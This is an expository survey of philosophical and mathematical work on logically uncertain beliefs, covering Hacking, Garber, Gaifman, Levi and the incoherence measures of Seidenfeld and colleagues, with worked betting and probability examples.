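If e is false, the opponent keeps the 5 cents. If e is true, the opponent loses 5 cents on the small ticket but sells the bettor a $1 ticket on h at the new price of 80 cents. The two tickets on h cancel out, leaving the opponent with a gain of 20 cents on them, or 15 cents overall. The bettor loses either way. The scheme does not work against someone who has no plan and changes their mind after thinking, because the opponent cannot tell in advance which way to bet.

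Hacking's definition of a Bayesian depended on this point. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey later called himself a Bayesian but said he was not one by Hacking's definition. Jeffrey had proposed a rule for experiences, such as a glimpse in bad light, that change a person's beliefs without teaching them anything they could put into a sentence. Pettigrew draws a parallel with logical learning, which can also rule out possibilities that the person had no sentence for.

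### When a calculation is worth its price

The weaker axioms make it possible to put a value on calculation because they don't require people to know the result already. In Hacking's example, someone must choose among three possible answers to a binary multiplication. The answers' probabilities and the prizes for choosing correctly are as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Prize if right | Value of guessing it |
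|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Second | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Third | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

Every guess has an expected value of 80 cents. Someone who does the multiplication will win the prize for the right answer, so before starting they can expect 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40, which is $1.60 more than from guessing. If each step costs 25 cents, the person should calculate if the multiplication takes six steps ($1.50) or fewer, and guess if it takes seven ($1.75) or more.

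This answers Savage's question without paradox when the person knows how many steps are needed. If they don't know, they can assign probabilities to the number of steps. Someone who thinks the multiplication is equally likely to take four steps or ten expects to pay $1.75 and should not begin. But if they have already done four steps without finishing, the remaining six will cost $1.50, and they should go on.

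As the time and effort needed for each step fall to zero, it becomes rational to do every calculation that might affect a choice. Pettigrew uses this to explain what is right about the standard theory. A reasoner who could do logic instantly and effortlessly would have no excuse for logical ignorance, but could still reasonably remain ignorant of many facts about the world, because learning them would require paying for telescopes and laboratories.

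In section 14 of the paper, Hacking considered when checking one's own beliefs is worth the effort. People have a great many beliefs, and finding out whether they conflict also takes calculation. Suppose a shopkeeper who sells insurance thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that an hour checking the price list would reveal a mistake that would otherwise lose $100. The check is therefore worth about $5. If the shopkeeper can earn more than that by serving customers for the hour, it is reasonable to leave the list alone, even while suspecting that something in it may be wrong.

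The shopkeeper's figure of 1 in 20 is itself an unchecked belief. The shopkeeper could check it, with further effort, and then ask whether that check was worthwhile. If every decision about thinking required an earlier one, no one could begin. This regress is probably the best candidate for the paradox that Savage suspected. It is harmless as long as people may at some point act on a probability they have not examined. The weaker axioms allow this, but the standard ones do not, because anyone who obeys them has already examined every consequence.

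### Does the theory permit almost any belief?

Eells agreed that the standard axioms were unrealistic but called Hacking's axioms "much too weak". If the opponent knows no more than the bettor, then the opponent will also miss any inconsistency that the bettor has missed. On Eells's reading, Hacking forbids only incoherence that people know about, so everyone sets their own standard for how obvious a logical fact must be before they can be blamed for missing it.

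An example from Pettigrew shows how little the axioms can require. Suppose someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person has not yet looked at how the sentences are built. For them, all eight ways of making the three sentences true or false are possible, so the axioms allow any three probabilities between 0 and 1. The person can give A probability 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, even though C must be true whenever A is.

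The person loses this freedom as they learn. Once they recognize that C means "A or B", they can rule out four of the eight possibilities. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and its probability cannot exceed the sum of theirs. With 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the probability of C must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If the person then finds that A and B cannot both be true, the probability of C must be 0.9.

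Pettigrew also has a rule for how probabilities should change, which Hacking's static axioms lacked. Suppose someone understands what C means and assigns probabilities of 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. These figures imply a probability of 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6 that A and B are both true. If a truth table rules this out, the person removes that 1/6 and scales up the remaining 5/6 to make 1. The probability that A alone is true rises from 1/12 to 1/10, and the probability that B alone is true rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Because A and B cannot both be true, these are also the new probabilities of A and B, and the new probability of C is their sum, 7/10.

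The theory therefore permits almost any belief only to people who have noticed almost nothing. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objected that a requirement to be certain of whatever one has established is empty, because any given truth might be one that somebody has not established. Pettigrew replies that the requirement can still constrain individual people. For example, a logic teacher violates it if she has derived a formula many times but, because of some lapse, is only 50% confident in it.

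Eells's reading of the axioms also seems too generous to the bettor. Someone who prices each of the ten digits at 20 cents, knowing that no two can both be right, violates Hacking's second or third axiom even if they have never added up the prices. An opponent who had not added them up either would miss the chance of a profit, so the betting theorem matches the axioms only if the opponent can add ten prices. But if the opponent may do that much arithmetic, one can ask why they may not do a little more, and eventually compute the digit. Hacking's axioms do not specify how much arithmetic is permitted, and in this respect Eells is right that they lack an objective standard.

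Pettigrew notes that Hacking used Good's theorem on the value of information to argue that people are at fault when they neglect reasoning whose expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes. This gives sensible results in many cases. A competent reasoner who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" is at fault, because a second's thought would remove the doubt. A first-year student who is unsure of a longer formula has a better excuse than a teacher, because deriving it would take the student more effort.

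But people calculate the expected benefit with their own probabilities. In the binary multiplication example, the axioms allow a person to be 98% sure of the first answer and give each of the others 1%, for no good reason. Guessing the first answer is then worth $1.96, and calculating is worth 0.98 × $2 + 0.01 × $2 + 0.01 × $4 = $2.02. The gain is 6 cents, but even one step costs 25 cents. By the rule meant to catch lazy reasoners, this person is right not to calculate, because of their groundless confidence. Good's theorem gives grounds to criticize people who are uncertain and do nothing about it, but not people whose unfounded certainty makes every calculation look useless.

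Eells proposed instead that the facts a rational person must recognize should depend on how complex those facts are, or that rationality should come in objective degrees according to how complex a fact someone can still recognize. He did not attempt to define the measure of complexity, which would be hard. Length is a poor guide, since short questions about pi can be very hard to answer, and a formula several pages long can be obviously true if it has the form "p or not p". A better measure would count the steps needed to find the answer, which is closer to what logical induction did in 2016 by limiting bettors to polynomial time. But even a good measure would only determine which facts a person must recognize, not how strongly they should believe the rest, so it would not address the 98% confidence in the first answer whenever the multiplication was hard enough.

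## Old evidence and learning that a theory explains it, 1980 to 1990

In the 1970s, philosophers of science who used Bayes' theorem to explain how observations support theories generally accepted logical omniscience as a harmless idealization. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a common kind of scientific argument that this approach could not explain. Daniel Garber soon traced the failure to the assumption of logical omniscience.

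On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). But scientists often argue for a new theory from facts they have known for years. Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) gives the example of Mercury's orbit. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves around the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the discrepancy in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb recalculated it around 1890. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and other physicists found this a very powerful argument for the theory.

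Let H be general relativity and E the discrepancy. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) = 1. A certainty stays certain on any supposition that has a positive probability, so P(E|H) = 1 too. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1/1 = P(H),

and E does not support H at all. It hardly helps to say that astronomers were only nearly certain. If H implies E and P(E) is 0.99, learning E raises a probability of 0.2 for H to only about 0.202.

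One might instead use the probability that scientists would have given E if they had not known it. This is easy for evidence from coin tosses, because everyone had a probability for the result just before the tosses. Glymour pointed out that there was no such moment in the case of Mercury. Le Verrier and Newcomb had both relied on an approximation that nobody had proved sound, and Eric Doolittle removed that doubt only in 1912, by calculating the discrepancy in another way. Belief in E had grown over some sixty years, so it is unclear which year's probability to use. Eells added that knowing E might once have saved a scientist's life, in which case the scientist would now have no degrees of belief at all without it.

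### What Einstein learned in 1915

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objected that imaginary probabilities also fail to explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915. Einstein already knew about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but he learned that his theory implied it. His surprise matters because a theory constructed to fit a known fact gains no support from fitting it. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, notes that Einstein had not used the discrepancy to construct general relativity, and that Einstein wrote of having heart palpitations when he found that the theory implied it.

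A logically omniscient scientist could not have had this experience, because they would see everything a theory implies as soon as someone proposed it, and the theory's first probability would already reflect all of it. Garber concluded that the problem of old evidence comes from assuming logical omniscience, and that a theory of learning from experience also needs an account of learning logic.

Garber showed that Good's dynamic probability does not solve this problem, although it seems suited to it. Under Good's axiom, someone who sees that H implies E sets P(E|H) to 1. Einstein was already certain of E, so his P(E|H) was already 1, and the discovery would have changed nothing.

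Even when E is uncertain, dynamic probability does not determine how discovering that H implies E should change the probability of H. Suppose P(H) is 0.4 and P(H and E) is 0.3. Someone who makes the discovery must set these equal, but can do so by lowering P(H) to 0.3, raising P(H and E) to 0.4, or moving both to 0.5. Garber wanted a definite answer, so he proposed treating the discovery like any other evidence and updating on it by Bayes' theorem. This requires "H implies E" to have a probability below 1 beforehand, even if it is true.

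### An implication as a single unanalysed sentence

Garber gave up the idea of one language that can express all of science. He compared his version of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. For Mercury these are H, E and "H implies E". All three are *atomic*, meaning that they have no internal structure in the calculator. The scientist still knows what "H implies E" means and can try to prove it on paper, outside the calculator.

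This changes which bets guarantee a loss. With three atomic sentences, the possible states of the world are the eight combinations of true and false, and "H implies E" is false in four of them. A bet against it wins in those four states, so coherence does not require it to have probability 1, even if H does imply E. Hacking had reached this result by weakening the axioms, but Garber kept the axioms and changed the list of possibilities.

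So far the new sentence could mean anything. To make it behave partly like an implication, Garber required that for all ordinary sentences A and B,

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

This is a probabilistic version of modus ponens. It gives probability 0 to any state in which A is true, "A implies B" is true and B is false. For example, someone who is certain that A implies two contradictory things must give A probability 0.

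Garber proved that the condition does not bring logical omniscience back. He starts by giving every consistent combination of the ordinary sentences a probability above 0. For any theory A that propositional logic neither proves nor refutes, he then treats "A implies B" as true in exactly the states where A is false. A and "A implies B" are never true together, so both sides of the condition are 0 and it holds. "A implies B" has the same probability as "not A", which is strictly between 0 and 1. Similar choices cover the remaining cases, except that "A implies B" must have probability 0 if A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

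The construction proves that uncertainty about implications is coherent, but it describes a very odd reasoner, who on learning that a theory implies anything at all would conclude that the theory is false. It also cannot represent old evidence, because it gives probability 1 to no ordinary sentence except a tautology. Garber therefore proved another theorem. Choose any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for H and for "H implies E", where H and E are separate atomic sentences. There are then infinitely many coherent ways to satisfy the condition, keep P(E) at 1, and have the discovery that H implies E raise P(H). His own example uses these probabilities:

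| | "H implies E" is true | "H implies E" is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The table leaves out the four states in which E is false, since they have probability 0. Before a scientist proves that H implies E, P(H) is 0.4. The proof rules out the second column and raises P(H) to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although E had probability 1 all along.

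### When an implication should raise confidence

If the top row were instead 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the totals would be the same, but the discovery would lower P(H) from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber noted that learning "H implies E" raises P(H) exactly when that sentence is more probable if H is true than if H is false, but he could not find an illuminating description of when one should expect this.

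Jeffrey took up the question in the same volume. He supposed that Isaac Newton had expected his theory of gravity, if true, to explain the facts about the tides, whatever they were. Finding that it did explain them would support the theory. By contrast, finding that a theory of acupuncture implied the right value for the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, would make that theory less credible, because it probably contradicts itself and therefore implies everything.

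With help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey worked out conditions under which explaining a known fact must support a theory. In a simplified version by Eells, they are:

1. The scientist is certain of E and gives H a positive probability.
2. The scientist is unsure whether H implies E and whether it implies "not E", but is sure that it does not imply both.
3. Learning that H implies one or the other, without learning which, would not lower the scientist's confidence in H.
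4. The modus ponens condition holds.

Suppose Newton gives H probability 0.3, and that after hearing that H implies something definite about the tides, he would still give it 0.3 and would think it 60% likely that what H implies is true. H is false if it implies something false, so the whole 0.3 must come from the cases in which H implies the truth. Within those cases, the probability of H is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Learning that the implication is correct raises the probability of H in the same way whenever the scientist was less than certain that it would be.

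Eells objected that the third condition excludes many ordinary cases. A scientist might give H probability 0.6 and think it equally likely to imply E or "not E". If the scientist learns only that H implies one of them, there is an even chance that H implies "not E", which is false, so P(H) falls to 0.5 or less and the condition fails. Yet learning that H implies E might still raise P(H) to 0.9. Eells doubted that any general rule could pick out the right cases, because so much depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else the scientist believes. This seems right, but the model then only records the scientist's own judgment that the implication would count in the theory's favour.

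### How much logic the reasoner must still know

The calculator requires the reasoner to be certain of every tautology built from its atomic sentences. Eells thought that this put the limit on logical knowledge in the wrong place. The reasoner must be certain of a tautology with a hundred atomic sentences but may doubt "everything that is F is F", because a sentence about "everything" counts as atomic. Two sentences in the calculator might also be related exactly as a theory and its evidence are related outside it. The reasoner must then be certain that the first is not true while the second is false, yet may be unsure whether the theory implies the evidence. Howson calls this selective blindness.

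Garber had anticipated part of the objection and suggested that one could also require certainty about "A implies B" whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of the calculator's language. This would still allow uncertainty about the implications that interest scientists, which usually depend on more than propositional logic. The best reply to the rest of the objection is that a calculator is a tool for one problem and does not have to describe a whole mind. Einstein's problem needs only three atomic sentences and a truth table of eight rows, which is easy to work through, and a user who is unsure about some long tautology can enter it as a single atomic sentence.

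This defence works well for Mercury, but it doesn't extend well to logical uncertainty in general. The user has to decide which logical facts to hide from the calculator, and hiding the difficult ones can hide easy ones too. For example, if the ten sentences giving the possible values of a distant digit of pi are treated as atomic, the calculator allows each to have probability 0.1, but it also allows each to have probability 0.9 unless the user adds that exactly one of them is true.

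The modus ponens condition also barely constrains the meaning of "implies". Garber noted that it would hold even if "A implies B" meant "A and B". It also allows someone to be certain that A implies B and that B implies C while doubting that A implies C. One can add further conditions, but each brings the reasoner closer to logical omniscience.

Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, tried adding *conditional proof*, the rule that A implies B if one can derive B after assuming A. In his probabilistic version, "A implies B" has probability 1 if B would be certain given A whatever the person went on to learn. But someone who is certain of the evidence E remains certain of it whatever they learn. The rule therefore gives "H implies E" probability 1 from the start for every theory H, and the original problem returns.

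A defender of the model can answer that the rule is too strong, since being sure of Mercury's orbit is no reason to think that a theory of acupuncture implies it. Van Fraassen saw no way to weaken the rule except by considering the imaginary probabilities that the person might have had without knowing E, which the model was meant to avoid. The defender can still let the scientist who uses the calculator decide what "implies" means, but then the model does not explain how an implication differs from any other information that favors the theory.

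Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Howson argues that physicists have always regarded Mercury's orbit itself as the evidence for general relativity, not the fact that the theory implies it. He prefers a form of Bayesianism that compares how probable the theory and its rivals make E, without treating E as already certain. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also maintains that there was never a real problem. Howson's view may well be the better account of why Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, but it does not replace a theory of logical learning, because Einstein still had to calculate what his theory implied and had reason to be unsure until he finished.

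### Where the first probabilities come from

In Garber's model, unlike in Good's and Hacking's theories, a reasoner can learn a logical fact through Bayes' theorem, as if it were the result of an experiment, and get a definite new probability for every other sentence in the language. But these new probabilities depend on the ones the reasoner starts with, which the model does not supply. In the table, "H implies E" starts at 0.4 because Garber chose that number, and his theorem works just as well for 0.01 or 0.99.

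Glymour had heard the proposal from Garber before publishing his chapter, and had agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. He thought the interesting question was what kind of connection it must be, and that degrees of belief were a side issue. But degrees of belief are what matter most to someone in the middle of a calculation. Partway through the work on Mercury, a physicist might have had good reasons to think the theory would or would not give the right answer. To represent those reasons, the physicist would need an atomic sentence for each intermediate result that might matter. With twenty such sentences, the physicist would have to supply a probability for each of more than a million combinations of true and false.

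## Gaifman's local probabilities and degrees of incoherence, 1964 to 2012

Garber's reasoner has opinions about only a handful of atomic sentences. In 1964 the Israeli logician Haim Gaifman had started with the opposite case, a reasoner with an opinion about every sentence of a rich language. That reasoner had to be logically omniscient, and forty years later Gaifman proposed a version that works with a limited set of sentences at a time. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, instead let a reasoner's beliefs be incoherent and measured how incoherent they were.

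### Probability over a whole language

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's language had names for individuals and terms for simple properties, such as being red, but it could not express "all" or "some". The Polish logician Jerzy Łoś wrote on the axioms of probability in 1955. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, extended the programme to full first-order languages, which can also express "all", "some" and relations between things.

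The theory uses *models*, each of which specifies everything that is true in one possible world. For three tosses of a coin there are eight models, one for each sequence of heads and tails, and the sentence "exactly two tosses land heads" is true in three of them. Any distribution of a total weight of 1 over the models gives coherent probabilities if each sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Every coherent set of probabilities also comes from some such distribution. When there are infinitely many models, the weights form a *measure*, a generalization of length or area that can give weight to a set of models even if no single model in the set has weight.

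A theorem is true in every model, so its weight is always 1. Changing the weights therefore cannot produce any doubt about it.

Sentences about "all" need a rule beyond the ordinary probability axioms. Suppose someone will toss a coin forever, and a reasoner gives probability 0.1 to its having heads on both sides and 0.9 to its being fair. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 0.1 + 0.9/2^n, which falls towards 0.1 as n grows. Intuitively, "every toss lands heads" should then have probability 0.1, but the ordinary axioms also allow 0.05. The other 0.05 goes to nonstandard models, which no finite run of heads can rule out. In these models, tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on all land heads, but some later toss, whose number is not an ordinary integer, lands tails.

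The *Gaifman condition* excludes these cases. It requires the probability of "for every n, F(n)" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "F(1) and F(2) and ... and F(n)". A reasoner who satisfies it and sees ten heads in a row raises the probability of "every toss lands heads" from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 0.991. This probability approaches 1 as more heads appear. The reasoner who started at 0.05 never assigns the statement a probability above 0.5.

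In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) proved in general that confidence in a statement about all cases approaches 1 as its instances are confirmed if and only if the statement starts with a positive probability and the Gaifman condition holds for it. They also showed that a reasoner cannot both satisfy the condition everywhere and give a positive probability to every sentence that is free of contradiction. For example, if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem they cannot refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". But in that case no particular number encodes a proof of a contradiction, so the condition gives the sentence probability 0.

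Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition after Gaifman in 1966 and extended the theory to languages with infinitely long sentences. Gaifman and Marc Snir then added empirical vocabulary to the language of arithmetic and proved that a reasoner who keeps collecting suitable evidence will, with probability 1, come to believe the truth about every sentence.

Gaifman and Snir compared this guarantee to the law of large numbers, because it holds only under the reasoner's own probabilities. They also proved that two reasoners who start with different opinions will come to agree, as long as neither gives probability 0 to something the other thinks possible. After ten heads, someone who started by giving the two-headed coin probability 0.1 is at 0.991 and someone who started at 0.5 is at 0.999, but someone who started at 0 is still at 0. Gaifman and Snir called such zeros dogmatic and showed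 that a reasoner can avoid more of them only by using probabilities that are more complex to define.

In their models, only the empirical facts vary. Toss 13 lands heads in some models and tails in others, but the natural numbers are the same in all of them, so every sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This requires more than coherence does, because the reasoner must also know whether arithmetical sentences are true when the axioms neither prove nor refute them. No program could compute all of the reasoner's beliefs, which became a problem when AI researchers took up the theory. Gaifman later remarked that the approach builds in logical omniscience.

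### A limited set of sentences

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers he believed to be prime, including the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not prime, without finding its factors, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's belief is false in every model of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 0. Yet Mersenne knew what a prime was, and nobody in 1644 could easily have shown him his mistake.

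Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) makes room for such a person by limiting where the axioms apply:

1. The reasoner has a finite set of available sentences.
2. A proof counts only if every sentence in it belongs to this set. Such a proof is *local*.
3. Sentences that a local proof shows to be equivalent count as the same. Together with their combinations by "and", "or" and "not", they form what Gaifman called a *local algebra*.
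4. The probabilities must obey the usual axioms within the local algebra.

For example, let N be a very large number given by a formula that nobody has evaluated. Let A be "N is divisible by 6" and B be "the digits of N add up to a multiple of 3". A implies B, but the natural proof uses a third sentence, C, "N is divisible by 3". Any number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3, and the digits of any number divisible by 3 add up to a multiple of 3. If the set of available sentences contains A and B but not C, the reasoner cannot write out this proof, and all four combinations of truth values for A and B remain open.

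One number in six is divisible by 6, and about one in three has a digit sum divisible by 3, so the reasoner might set P(A) = 1/6 and P(B) = 1/3. Having noticed no connection, the reasoner might also treat A and B as independent, like the results of two dice. The probabilities are then:

| | B is true | B is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1/18 | 2/18 | 1/6 |
| A is false | 5/18 | 10/18 | 5/6 |
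| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

"If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the reasoner gives it probability 16/18, or about 0.89. The local algebra allows this even though "If A then B" is a theorem.

Now suppose the reasoner thinks of C and adds it to the available set, together with "if A then C" and "if C then B". The proof from A to B becomes local, so the 2/18 in the top right of the table must move to other cases, but the axioms for the larger set don't determine which. Pettigrew's rule, which removes the impossible case and scales up the rest, gives P(A) = 1/16 and P(B) = 3/8. A better revision would keep the original estimates of 1/6 and 1/3, which were good and already fit the implication, by giving 1/6 to "A and B", 1/6 to "B but not A" and 2/3 to neither. The scaling rule doesn't distinguish between the original frequencies, which had evidence behind them, and the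 independence of A and B, which was only a guess.

Gaifman's limit is more definite than Hacking's, which depends on what a person knows, because anyone can check mechanically whether a local proof exists when the list of sentences is finite. But a person's list can change from moment to moment, and Gaifman stressed that the probabilities shift with the context. For example, a mathematician may treat a lemma as certain while using it in a proof, then become less sure of it when going back to check its details.

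The theory still gives no rule for choosing probabilities within the local algebra. If the set contains the ten possible values of a digit of pi and the statement that exactly one of them is right, but not the steps of the calculation, the axioms permit a probability of 0.1 for each value. Like Good's axioms, they also permit unequal probabilities with nothing to support them.

### The argument from primality tests

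To show that probabilities for arithmetical statements have a practical use, Gaifman pointed to the probabilistic tests that computer scientists use to find large primes. In the best-known of these, by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, a program testing an odd number picks a random smaller number, called a *base*, and does a short calculation with it. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number above 9 fails with at least three quarters of them. For instance, 2^67 − 1 passes with base 2 but fails with most others. A composite number therefore has at most a (1/4)^k chance of passing k independent tests, which is less than one in a trillion for twenty tests. Cryptographic software uses such tests to choose primes for its keys, so people act on the results every day without a proof.

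The one in a trillion is the chance that a composite number would pass, and a defender of the standard axioms can correctly answer that this chance lies in the choice of bases, not in n, which either is prime or isn't. But someone who wants to use n in a key needs to know how likely n is to be composite, given that it passed. By Bayes' theorem, this depends on how likely n was to be prime before the tests. For a random number of about a hundred digits, that probability is about 1/230, or odds of 229 to 1 against. Twenty passes multiply the odds in favour of primality by at least 4^20, which raises them to at least about 4.8 billion to 1.

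The calculation depends on the prior probability of 1/230. A coherent reasoner would use 0 or 1 instead, so the tests would change nothing. The argument is persuasive because the person running the tests already uses a probability for an arithmetical statement, whether or not they admit it. It doesn't show that the probabilities must come from a local algebra, and the 1/230 comes from the frequency of primes among numbers of that size, which is not part of Gaifman's axioms.

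### Levi on commitment and performance

The philosopher Isaac Levi, Gaifman's colleague at Columbia University, thought that none of this called for new axioms. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes the distinction between commitment and performance as one of four cornerstones of Levi's theory of knowledge. Someone who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to believing everything that follows from them, including the right digit of pi. Working out those consequences is a matter of performance, and everyone's performance falls short. For Levi, the axioms of probability describe commitments, so people's failure to meet them is a reason to improve their performance, through training or with a calculator, and not an objection to the axioms. Levi replied to Gaifman directly in *Gaifman* (2004), published in the same volume of the journal *Synthese*.

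Gaifman rejected the view that limited deductive ability is a defect in a reasoner. Every reasoner has finite time and memory, and people often reason well about these limits, as when they decide whether to spend an hour on a calculation. A theory that counts every unproved theorem as a mistake gives them little help with such decisions.

Levi's distinction does explain why people accept correction, which Gaifman's theory leaves unexplained. If Mersenne had seen Cole's multiplication, he would surely have withdrawn 2^67 − 1 from his list. He would have thought that he had been wrong all along, not that the number had become composite for him because his set of sentences had grown. It is natural to say that his earlier beliefs about multiplication had already committed him to the answer.

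The distinction also fits Levi's wider account of belief. As Olsson explains, Levi followed the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that people need to justify changing their minds, but not what they already fully believe, because they see no serious possibility that it is false. On this view, a person who finds the digit of pi has not changed their mind, since they were already committed to the answer.

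Levi's view gives little guidance to someone who has to act before doing the calculation. Mersenne believed the axioms of arithmetic and also believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. These beliefs contradict each other, and a contradiction implies every sentence. On Levi's view, this shows that Mersenne needed to give something up, but it doesn't tell him how much to bet on 2^127 − 1, another number on his list, which is prime. Nor does it help someone with no firm opinion, who is committed to the right answer but can't find it before the bet closes. Levi and Gaifman were to some extent answering different questions, since Levi described the standard by which people correct their mistakes and Gaifman wanted probabilities they could use in the meantime.

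### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane returned to Savage's example of the remote digit of pi in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They considered three strategies for using probability to express doubts about mathematics: setting aside some of the evidence, changing the range of things the probabilities are about, or keeping both and tolerating some incoherence.

They used a character of Good's, the Statistician's Stooge, to set evidence aside. The Stooge is an assistant who sees all the information but passes on only part of it, so that the statistician can judge that part simply and honestly. Suppose the Stooge knows that a bet concerns the 87,653rd digit of pi, but tells the statistician only that it concerns one entry in a long table in which the ten digits occur about equally often. The statistician can then give each digit probability 0.1 without incoherence,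 because on this information the entry could be any of the ten.

This breaks the rule that people should use all the evidence they have. It also leaves the hard choice to the Stooge. When the question is whether a large number is prime, the statistician's probability depends on which possible divisors the Stooge has ruled out. If the Stooge reveals the number itself, a coherent statistician must assign probability 0 or 1. People usually have to be their own Stooges, and someone who has read that the digit is from pi can't easily pretend not to know.

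Garber and Gaifman followed the second strategy, Garber by treating implications as atomic sentences and Gaifman by using a local algebra. Seidenfeld and colleagues objected that both approaches still require omniscience, though over a smaller domain. Garber's reasoner has to know every tautology in the calculator, and Gaifman's has to find every local proof and make all its probabilities consistent with those proofs.

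Another weakness is that probabilities can be coherent in the local algebra and still expose a bettor to a sure loss. In the toy case, the local algebra would also have allowed P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3. An opponent who knows that A implies B can sell the bettor a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and buy one on B for 30 cents. Tickets pay according to arithmetic, so the ticket on A never pays unless the ticket on B does too, and the bettor loses at least 30 cents whatever N turns out to be. Gaifman could reply, as Hacking did, that a fair opponent would know no more than the bettor, but real opponents may know more.

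Seidenfeld and colleagues preferred to accept that such a bettor is incoherent and measure the degree of incoherence. They had been developing such measures since the 1990s. Because doubling every bet doubles the guaranteed loss, they divided the loss by a measure of the size of the bets. If a ticket pays c dollars, an amount fixed by mathematics, and the bettor's price is P(X), an opponent who trades one ticket gains |c − P(X)| for certain. In the version of the measure they call neutral, this difference is the rate of incoherence.

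A bettor prices a ticket on each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi at 10 cents, and the digit is 7. The ticket on 7 pays $1, so its rate is |1 − 0.1| = 0.9. The other tickets pay nothing, so each has a rate of 0.1. A second bettor, who has ruled out every value but 7 and 8 and prices those two tickets at 50 cents each, has a worst rate of 0.5. A bettor who has fully calculated the digit has a rate of 0. The standard theory classes the first two bettors alike as incoherent, although the second has plainly made progress.

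An incoherent person also needs a way to price new bets. The usual price for an uncertain payment is its expected value. Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed applying the same formula to incoherent probabilities and called the result a *pseudo-expectation*. For a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd, the bettor with ten equal prices adds the 10-cent prices of the five odd digits and gets 50 cents.

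The rule is meant to keep existing incoherence from growing, and it does so here. The true payment is the one for 7, and the pseudo-expectation differs from it only because of the weight on wrong digits, which totals 0.9. If every ticket pays between $0 and $1, the price can be wrong by at most 90 cents, and the bettor's worst rate was already 0.9. The ticket on odd digits has a rate of 0.5. If the bettor ignored the rule and priced that ticket at 1 cent, the rate would be 0.99.

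Their main example of learning concerns the number 2/π, about 0.6366. The Comte de Buffon showed in the eighteenth century that a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines one needle's length apart has a chance of exactly 2/π of crossing a line. Someone who doesn't know the value of 2/π can treat it as an unknown chance, drop the needle many times and update by Bayes' theorem, as they would to estimate the bias of a coin.

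Suppose the person begins by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The price of a ticket that pays 2/π dollars is then 50 cents, and its rate of incoherence is |0.6366 − 0.5|, or about 0.137. After s crossings in n throws, Bayes' theorem gives a new price of (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the needle crosses a line 60 times in 100 throws, the price becomes 61/102, or about 0.598, and the rate falls to 0.039. After 10,000 throws, the typical error is about 0.005. A short run can increase the rate. Three misses in a row, which happen about 5% of the time, would lower the price to 0.2 and raise the rate to 0.437. But as the number of throws grows, the rate goes to 0 with probability 1.

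The person in this example becomes less incoherent by using ordinary statistics to learn a mathematical fact. Computer scientists routinely use random sampling in this way to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly.

The measure is seriously limited as a guide to belief because finding |c − P(X)| requires knowing c, which the bettor doesn't know. The measure also doesn't favour the natural answer about the digit of pi, which is to set equal prices for all ten digits. A bettor who does this has a worst rate of 0.9 for certain. A gambler who picks a digit blindly and claims to be sure of it has a worst rate of 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which also averages 0.9.

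Seidenfeld and colleagues conceded that they had not solved the problem for ordinary mathematical reasoning. When someone drops a needle, Buffon's theorem gives the chance of each result for every possible value of 2/π, and Bayes' theorem can use those chances. But no known chances connect a half-finished proof to the truth of the theorem being proved.

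## The problem reaches AI theory, 2009 to 2013

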